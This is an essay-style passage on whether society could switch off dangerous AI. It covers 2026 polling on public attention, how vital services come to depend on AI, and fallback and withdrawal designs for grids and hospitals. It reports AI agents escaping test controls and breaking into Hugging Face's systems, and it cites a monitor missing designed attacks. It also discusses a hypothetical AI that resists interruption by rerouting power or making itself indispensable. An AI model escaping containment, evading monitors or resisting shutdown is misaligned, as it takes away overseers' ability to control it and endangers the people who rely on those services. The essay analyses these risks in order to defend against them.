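Some people think that the public pays too much attention to the dangers of AI, and that fear will decide what happens. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that society was in a moral panic about AI. Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) that fears of new technologies peak and then fade, and that lawmakers should not write rules at the peak. Others expect fear to be useful. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an "AI Chernobyl", such as an attack by a narrow AI on a nuclear power station, could change public attitudes immediately.

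*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), explains how such fear could spread. People judge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind and partly by what others say about it. Each expression of alarm makes the next one more likely, and politicians who doubt the danger keep quiet. The same copying that keeps people in a smoke-filled room will make them run if their neighbours run.

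Nuclear power is the best example. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut down roughly half of its nuclear capacity, although none of its own reactors had failed. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the lost power. This is a problem for the dependence argument as well as the inattention objection, because a government deliberately gave up a large part of a vital service's supply and accepted serious harm to remove a danger that many experts thought was small.

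But Germany had coal plants and imported electricity to fall back on, and everybody could see Fukushima on television. Fear of this kind needs a trigger, which an AI accident might provide but a dangerous system that stayed hidden until the end would not. Fear may also fade quickly. Meadows (1995) complained that reporters first exaggerate an environmental threat and then, once everyone is scared, look for doubters to write about.

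The two views are therefore more compatible than they seem. People could ignore AI development for years, panic after an accident, and then lose interest again. A government frightened by a scandal about a public chatbot might also ban chatbots while ignoring a more capable model that a company uses only internally.

### Inattention and dependence

Inattention and dependence are competing explanations for any particular failure to stop a system. An inquiry could tell them apart by finding out whether officials knew about the danger but left the system on because hospitals needed it, or whether nobody had read the warnings.

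Over time, inattention can increase dependence. If nobody notices a service adopting AI, nobody pays to maintain its non-AI fallback, and stopping the system may do far more harm by the time a warning arrives. Dependence then makes it harder to persuade officials to stop the system and to act in time.

Suppose that dependence halves the chances of the last two steps, to 0.25 and 0.35, while perfect attention raises the first two to 1. The chance of a shutdown would be:

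| | Little dependence | Heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor attention | 14% | 3.5% |
| Perfect attention | 35% | about 9% |

On these invented numbers, solving only one of the problems leaves a shutdown unlikely.

Dependence can also attract attention. A model that runs in thousands of hospitals has many users who may notice something odd, and regulators who have a reason to inspect it. An unreleased model has few of either, but it is much easier to stop because nobody outside the company relies on it directly. So the systems that get the least attention may not be the hardest to turn off. The exception would be a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which outsiders cannot examine but staff use heavily for coding. Services that run on code it wrote could come to depend on it indirectly without anyone outside the company knowing.

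### Could a few people be enough?

Public indifference would matter much less if a few people with the authority to act were watching for danger. Such people at the FAA did not need public support to order every aircraft to land on 11 September 2001, and those at ERCOT did not ask for it before cutting off customers in Texas.

AI companies have sometimes held back because of their own findings too. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But postponing a release takes nothing away from existing customers, so this was a much easier decision than withdrawing a model that hospitals were using would have been.

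The people who see a danger often lack the authority to deal with it. METR's staff read Anthropic's private evidence but cannot order the company to do anything. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Ministers may have the legal power to intervene, but they know only what companies publish. Coxon says many executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press.

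*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that companies publish how they will decide whether to build more powerful models and how they will limit the risks of using them internally. It also calls for much stronger whistleblower protection, so that employees can report a company that breaks its own policies. Neither measure requires the public to follow AI closely, or companies to reveal how their models work. But someone in government still has to listen, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported in February 2026 that the subject got almost no attention in the White House and Congress.

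A few attentive engineers could probably stop a model that only their company used. But if stopping a model would disrupt hospitals across the country, officials would want public support, and people who had never heard of the danger would be unlikely to accept the disruption.

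## How much attention does AI development get in 2026?

By 2026 nearly all Americans had heard of AI, and about half were more concerned than excited about it, but hardly any called it the country's most important problem. Whether that counts as inattention depends on whether attention means being aware of AI, worrying about it, ranking it above other issues, or acting on it. For example, someone can express worry about AI when a pollster brings it up and still vote only on food prices.

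Nearly all the polls discussed here are American, and opinion elsewhere could be quite different.

### Awareness and worry

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 48% had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Another 48% had heard a little. The simplest version of the inattention objection, that people do not know AI exists, is therefore wrong.

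When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, 29% of people mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone could have heard a lot about ChatGPT without knowing that companies were trying to build a superintelligence, or that a power company might use AI.

Pew has also repeatedly asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

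| Year | Had heard "a lot" about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | — | 37% |
| 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 52% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. It has hardly changed since, although many more people now say they have heard a lot about AI. The comparison is slightly rough because Pew changed the wording of the concern question after 2021 and dropped a short introduction from the awareness question in 2026. Still, concern has not faded the way Anthony Downs's theory of public attention might suggest it would.

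People can be concerned about AI in daily life without fearing a catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Some of the second group may never have thought about it until an interviewer asked, so the 38% is probably the better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. Even 38% is far too many to say that the public hasn't noticed it.

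In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, written for the polling centre AP-NORC, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled on 24–28 September thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Earlier polls had also found majorities concerned about the pace of AI, before that month's alarming news. Fox News found in January that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The three polls used different questions, and one included only registered voters, so they do not show whether opinion changed during the year.

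In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question it had asked in March. It found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The summer's events apparently had little effect on this opinion, though people could have become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their answer about daily life.

### Priority

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). The closest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", got 1% and had not risen above that since March. Some people who feared AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but unemployment also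 got only 1%, so the total would have been 2% even if all of them had meant AI.

The September survey began at the start of the month, so it may have missed much of the reaction to that month's warnings. But other issues still came first in the polls before the November elections. Pew surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*), and the economy was the top issue (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list at the end of October (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

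People can worry about an issue without naming it as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's September survey, terrorism and national security each got 1% too, and the US government has permanent agencies working on both. A low ranking for AI is therefore more worrying if few such institutions work on AI, or if those that do lack the authority to act.

A low ranking also affects what politicians do. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those surveyed, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. Staff who didn't expect AI to be among voters' top issues had little reason to spend much time on it.

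Candidates would not have lost many votes by supporting regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% of people wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Suppose 1% of voters chose between two candidates on this issue alone and split the same way. The candidate who supported the standards would gain a lead of about 0.8 percentage points. That is enough to decide a very close race, but a candidate could easily lose more by seeming indifferent to prices.

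### Action

Americans most often responded to AI by using it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. People's worries have evidently not stopped them from adopting AI, which is what we would expect if the dependence argument is right.

Data centres are the main exception. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Data centres also became an issue in major political races, which suggests that the opposition goes beyond answers to a poll. If residents block enough of them, they could slow AI development even if they have never thought about superintelligence. But blocking a new data centre would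 not help a hospital work without the AI it already uses.

Many people also doubt that anyone would act on their concerns. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure largely unchanged since 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. He brings up the film *The Terminator*, then adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One driver cannot speak for the country, but Theusch was clearly paying attention to the danger even though he felt powerless.

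### What drew attention in 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to contain them. They worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI later said, according to Axios, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The warning signs were therefore detectable, but OpenAI had no system that would have brought them to anyone's attention in time.

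The warnings became much louder in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of the month, and that weekend its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to slow AI progress. Hall notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed it, and that by Monday another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, had suggested mandatory kill switches. The race described in the dependence argument would seem to discourage the heads of competing companies from publicly asking for a slowdown, but asking was easy as long as nobody had to slow down first.

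President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. He had also said that people would "always have something to stop" dangerous AI systems. This is the simplest form of the belief in an off switch, and Trump perhaps has more power than anyone else to order a shutdown.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale called AI a newly prominent issue and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. Politicians may take more notice of those groups' results than of opinion polls, because the results suggest that they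 can support regulation without the industry's money defeating them.

Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay weakens MIRI's argument that America and China would never believe the same warning, because its warning was much like those from American researchers. However, it did not set policy, and China was still trying to catch up with American companies.

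On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN cannot make its members agree, so the call mainly showed how much of a diplomatic priority AI had become.

### What was the attention about?

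Candidates of both parties campaigned mostly on jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale. These are harms that voters can already see or easily imagine. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

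In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including large majorities of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About the same share wanted the government to protect workers. Campaigns may talk less about control because candidates have to choose their topics, while pollsters read out a list. Higher electricity bills are easier to campaign on than an AI system that might one day not stop when told to.

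In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A kill switch could help with either, but people who mainly fear criminals may prefer to catch them and keep the AI running.

Dependence on AI seems to have had very little attention. No one appears to have published a poll on whether people worry that hospitals or power companies will become unable to work without AI, or a media study counting how often news reports mention it. The Rutgers survey comes closest. In it, fewer than one in ten Americans said they would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Their answers may not carry over to AI running a power grid, because those are all decisions about individual people. Someone who would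 hate to have software decide on their parole might not mind it balancing the supply of electricity.

A more useful poll would ask how many days of disruption to hospitals, flights or electricity people would accept to stop an AI that experts thought had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The answers would test the claim that nobody would accept the harm of a shutdown, which both sides of the argument mostly assert without evidence.

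Some members of Congress did pay attention to AI in a vital service. They asked the FAA to suspend SMART, its air traffic planning tool, but had no visible effect on how fast the agency adopted it.

### Did attention change what anyone did?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began using an AI to monitor its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible answer to the inattention objection because staff must now pause an agent when they are unsure, whereas before they would presumably have let it continue. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

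Human attention to misbehaviour still depends on an AI monitor detecting it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor faced 40 attacks ten times each. It missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so a monitor would probably do better against ordinary misbehaviour.

Anthropic made a more costly change on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

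In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay, which is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors kept training. If longer delays had proportionally larger effects, Anthropic would have to delay training for well over a year to postpone those capabilities by a month.

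Two or three days would hardly help a service that had come to depend on AI, since the Pentagon needed seven months to replace a single model. But the estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks, and better security could help far more than the days themselves. A delay might also make it easier for other companies to wait. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI could exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A binding agreement of that kind could have a much larger effect than one company's pause.

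It is also unclear how much public attention contributed to the delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and he had been calling for a slowdown since September. The delay may be better evidence that a few worried people with authority can act than that polls or elections can make them act. Anthropic's new measures, like OpenAI's slower release of Astra in August, did not take any existing model away from customers.

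Governments moved more slowly. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of November, and British ministers had rejected a kill switch for Britain the week Coxon resigned. In Transformer's view, the elections made strong American legislation much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

### Which version of the objection survives?

The American public does notice AI development in 2026, though companies have certainly missed what their own models were doing. The criticism that people notice the wrong things is more plausible. It is unfair to the large majority who want AI kept under human control, but it seems right about dependence on AI, which pollsters and candidates said little about.

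The evidence best supports the view that public awareness has had little effect so far. The public has partly come to see the danger as serious, at least for AI in general, but persuading those with authority and getting them to act in time has barely begun. There was also plenty of fear in 2026 and it had little effect, so inattention is not necessarily what decided the outcome.

It could still do so. Only a few months passed between the Hugging Face breach and the elections, and legislatures rarely act that fast. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a fairer test, since its members know that 86% of the public supports independent safety standards. If they pass such standards but place no requirements on the hospitals and utilities that use AI, they will have addressed the danger people noticed but not the danger of vital services depending on AI.

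## Is lock-in avoidable?

Most critics of the dependence argument accept that vital services will use more AI but think lock-in is avoidable, because they expect people to adopt AI slowly, test it first and keep alternatives. A smaller group thinks a superintelligence could prevent its own shutdown whether or not vital services relied on it.

### Will slow adoption leave enough time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that people will stay in control. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After somebody invents a method, companies have to turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations rearrange their work. A better model does little to speed up these later stages, which are slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

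The evidence in AI as Normal Technology includes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals have had reason to be cautious too. A sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor add the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

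The deployment record mostly supports them so far, since the AI tools operators have announced rarely control vital services by themselves. But the FAA extended SMART to the whole country only 50 days after its launch, so even air traffic control can adopt an advisory tool quickly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

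Slow adoption also does not prevent lock-in. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Yet by 1931 President Hoover thought the country could not safely go without power for an instant. Americans had about half a century to keep other ways of running their pumps, lifts and hospitals, but mostly had no reason to pay for them.

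Competition makes lock-in harder to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, either the person will start approving actions without checking them or the company will lose to "a less safe solution". They expect regulation to stop companies from competing by cutting safety, because it can make them bear the cost of poor safety, as it did for steamboats and meatpacking. They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

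Everyone can see who was responsible when a self-driving car hits somebody, but a power company can let its fallback decay without an accident drawing attention to it. In this respect, dependence is more like social media, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a case where regulators acted slowly because harm was hard to trace to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rivalry between countries is one of the main reasons to expect hasty adoption.

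In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting AI models. They mostly discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a service that can recover from an attack on its computers is also better able to manage without an AI. They concede that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming" and that many hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. A government that has underinvested in defences against existing attacks may also be slow to fund ways of running services without AI, which nobody has needed yet.

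### Would engineers hand vital systems to untested machines?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people who predict an AI disaster forget how careful engineers are and write as if they will "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines". Rich societies once tolerated large numbers of accidents. Governments and engineers then studied them and changed designs and rules, and accidental death rates in industry, transport and the home fell by more than 95% from their peaks. Pinker expects people to test and adjust AI in the same way.

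There is plenty of evidence that engineers take this kind of care. Refineries and chemical plants, as Feldgoise and colleagues note, have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. But the dependence argument can apply even when engineers are careful and hand over work gradually. The hospital in MIRI's example could test its AI thoroughly, find that it saved lives, and give it a little more work each year. These good results would lead the hospital to stop training doctors to work without the AI.

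Somebody has to take an AI away from a service to find out how well the service would run without it, because testing the AI shows only how well the service runs with it.

Learning from accidents does not solve this problem either, because a neglected fallback causes no accidents while the main system works. Some Spanish ambulance services had old radios that staff hardly knew how to use, which did no harm until the blackout of April 2025. Pinker's safety culture would then improve the radios for the next blackout. This works well for failures that people survive and can learn from, but it is less reassuring for a failure that might happen only once.

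### Can another model take over?

If one model can replace another, a service may depend on AI without being stuck with a dangerous system. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, but it had not prepared for the change. A hospital that paid two suppliers from the start, and regularly sent work to both, might be able to switch in minutes.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise AI developers to arrange fallback options with their customers before an emergency. They warn that customers may come to depend on what a new model can do, which makes it harder to restrict. They also worry that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose business to competitors that care less about safety.

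The replacement might have the same fault. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, they may fail together. Buying from different companies does not necessarily prevent this. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and each version was run through a million tests. The programs were usually right, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. As many as eight versions failed on the same test.

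Language models have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies made them.

Wrong answers on a test are very different from a hidden tendency to resist shutdown, so we cannot use the 60% figure to estimate how often two models would share a dangerous fault. But assuming they never do would be unwise. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken out of test environments, and customers of either company would probably consider the other as a replacement.

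A replacement can be worth having even if it may share the fault. Suppose that a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage. Switching to a rival's model costs $1 billion, but there is a 60% chance that it is equally dangerous. Going back to people and simpler software costs $10 billion and removes the danger completely. The best choice then depends on how likely the first model is to be dangerous:

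| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Keep it running |
| 0.25% to 1.5% | Switch to the rival's model |
| Above 1.5% | Go back to people and simpler software |

A second model is a good response to a mild suspicion, but for more serious suspicions a service still needs a fallback that works without advanced AI. Going back to an earlier version of the same model helps only if that version predates the fault.

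### Can a service keep something simpler?

The simpler backup systems that Conscious Entities suggests for air traffic control would not have to match the AI. If a backup could safely handle only 70% of flights, airlines could cancel the other 30%, which would inconvenience passengers but not endanger them.

The backup has to keep up with the service as it grows, though. Suppose an AI lets the same controllers handle 130 flights an hour instead of 100, and airlines fill the extra slots. Without the AI, those controllers could then handle only 77% of the traffic, even if they had lost no skill. An operator that uses AI to expand its service therefore needs a plan for quickly shrinking it again.

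Unused backups also decay, as Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983. The Conscious Entities essay mentions interrupting the AI on a regular schedule as a possible remedy. The AI could learn to stop its work in an orderly way, and staff would practice taking over.

The essay also imagines an automated paper clip factory that loses production whenever its owners shut it down and learns to avoid interruptions. The factory might reroute its power supply around the switches, or organize its work so that any stop would be catastrophic and make sure the owners knew. If so, an AI could deliberately make people dependent on it to protect itself.

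Researchers have proved that some learning algorithms can avoid this problem. Roughly, these algorithms learn as if the interruptions had not happened, so they gain nothing by preventing them. According to the essay, it is less clear whether other kinds of algorithm can avoid the problem, and the proofs may not apply to today's large models. A service should therefore keep its backup where the AI cannot alter it.

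### Would a superintelligence need our dependence?

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence would say that it matters little whether vital services depend on the system. A system that hid its plans, as *If Anyone Builds It* predicts, might copy itself to computers that nobody knew about, or disable anyone who could stop it. It could do either even if hospitals were able to work without it.

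Pinker also replies to this in his essay, saying that without human cooperation a hostile AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors, supply its power and give it robots. His argument was more convincing in 2019, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without anybody's cooperation. But breaking into computers is much easier than running a chip factory, and a system that still needed human workers and power stations would risk losing them if it fought people.

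Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI should be external to it, so that it cannot overcome them just by improving its own design. For example, an AI with no connection to a power station's controls does not gain one by becoming more intelligent, although it might persuade or trick someone who has access to them.

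The objection is a good reason not to rely on fallbacks as a defence against a superintelligence that is already acting against us. Fallbacks would still be worth having because they would reduce the disruption from shutting down less capable systems that showed warning signs, which might be the last systems people could reliably stop. Keeping people in charge of power stations and factories would also leave any later system more dependent on human help.

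### What is left of the dependence argument?

The critics show that using AI leads to lock-in only if a service loses all of its alternatives, or lets them become so poor that using them would do unacceptable harm. That usually takes years, during which the operator could prevent it at a modest cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulators to keep shutdown possible, Pinker on a culture that learns from accidents, and Conscious Entities on sensible design. All three safeguards are plausible, but none of these sources shows that operators will pay to maintain a fallback. Operators save money every year by neglecting one, and the neglect is easy to overlook and can go on for decades without consequences. It is therefore reasonable to say that people could become unable to turn off an AI, though not that they will, and that the risk is highest where nobody has to demonstrate that a service can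 run without the AI.

### How to keep withdrawal possible

**Separate backup controls.** The backup needs its own way to read sensors and operate equipment, and should not depend on the AI's network, accounts or power supply. Computer security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each user or program only the access its task requires. An AI that forecasts demand needs data from the grid but doesn't need to operate switches, so its operator can send it data without giving it access to the grid's controls.

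The people who would take over if the system were turned off need to regularly practice doing the work manually, not just read about it. They include technicians who maintain the old equipment and managers who decide which customers to disconnect first.

The experiment by Knight and Leveson suggests that a second supplier is most valuable when it uses a different method. For instance, a utility could pair a general-purpose model with a conventional forecasting program, which might be less accurate but would be unlikely to share a fault that came from training on internet data. The utility should also check whether both suppliers use the same underlying model or rent computers in the same data centre.

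**Staged withdrawal.** Operators can withdraw a system from one region or task at a time, and stop if something goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues list four options for developers besides shutting a model down: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, and prohibiting certain uses. In one of their scenarios, a developer limits use of a model but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved in advance. This exemption is sensible when the danger comes from criminals misusing the model, but if the model itself is dangerous, the exemption leaves it running where it could do the most harm.

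**Limits on what AI may control alone.** Some decisions on a power grid must be made too quickly for a person to check, but many others are slow or easy to reverse. An operator could let an AI adjust a power station's output within a narrow range, enforced by simple software, and require human approval to disconnect a city. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such rules to the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading was thought to have contributed. A circuit breaker on a stock market can halt trading, but a power grid has to keep running, so its circuit breaker would have to pass control to something else.

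### A control room that works without its AI one day a month

A hypothetical grid serves 7 million people and supplies an average of 10 gigawatts. Generating the electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour, or $9.6 million a day. An AI forecasts demand and recommends which power stations to run, which saves 1% of that cost. Once a month, staff do this work for 24 hours with older software. The automatic relays and frequency controls stay on, because no human could replace them.

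On the chosen day, operators disconnect the AI's outputs completely. If they only hid its recommendations from staff, the test would measure the staff's skill but could miss other software that still uses the AI. The AI continues to receive data through a one-way feed and records what it would have recommended, so engineers can compare its decisions with the staff's. Operators also keep extra power stations ready in case the human forecast is wrong.

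| Cost of one day without the AI | |
|---|---|
| Less efficient choice of power stations | $96,000 |
| 300 megawatts of extra reserve, at $10 per megawatt per hour | $72,000 |
| Ten extra staff | $10,000 |
| Total | $178,000 |

Twelve such days cost about $2.1 million a year. If maintaining the old software and training people to use it costs another $2 million, the total is $4.1 million, or about 60 cents for each person the grid serves. That total is roughly 0.1% of what the grid spends on generation.

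Suppose that suddenly losing the AI would cause a blackout 20% of the time if staff had not practised, but only 5% of the time if they had. A two-day blackout of this region would cost about $2 billion, judging by the 2003 blackout. Practice would therefore save an average of $300 million whenever the grid lost its AI, and would be worthwhile if the chance of such a loss were above 1.4% a year. Even a safe AI could be lost to a cyberattack, a supplier's bankruptcy or a bad software update.

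A practice day could cause a blackout, and the case for having one depends on keeping that risk very small. If the chance is one in 100,000, it adds an expected cost of $20,000 per practice day. If it is one in 1,000, it adds $2 million per practice day, or $24 million a year, and the practice is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the AI is above about 9% a year. An operator would be wise to start with a few hours on a mild spring night, with the AI on standby.

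On the first practice day, the program for scheduling repairs might stop because a supplier had connected it to the AI's forecasts without telling the control room. An inspection can miss this kind of indirect dependence. Later practice days would show whether dependence was growing. If the cost of a day without the AI rose from $178,000 to $400,000 in two years, with similar weather and fuel prices, staff were probably losing skill or the grid was becoming harder to run without AI. A regulator could publish the cost of a day without AI for every grid.

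If six crews work 12-hour shifts, practising one day a month gives each crew a turn only every three months, because each practice day involves two crews. The Polish doctors may have lost some of their skill in about that time, even though they practised far more. Crews would also need to practise on a simulator, especially for emergencies like the Texas cold spell, which nobody would choose for a real test. A single day cannot show whether staff could manage for seven months, because they can postpone training and paperwork for a day but not for that long.

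Grid operators already do something similar. NERC's reliability standards require them to test the backup for their main control centre every year and run it for at least two hours. But if the backup centre uses the same AI, the test doesn't show whether the grid can work without the AI.

### What governments require or advise

The most detailed official advice is CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies published with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises operators to:

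- keep a list of their AI components and of anything that relies on them;
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems;
- make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control;
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency plans;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also tell operators to ask suppliers how they build AI into their products, whether the products work without a constant internet connection, and when the operator can disable the AI features. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. This advice covers most of the measures the dependence argument supports, but it is voluntary and includes no schedule for practicing manual operation. An operator could therefore nominally follow it and still rarely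 switch the AI off.

The European Union's AI Act will set binding rules for high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

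These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The human oversight rules themselves have not changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline says that the whole law will take effect in 2028. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gave the EU more time. People who worry about dependence may also dislike the delay, since utilities can install a lot of software in that time.

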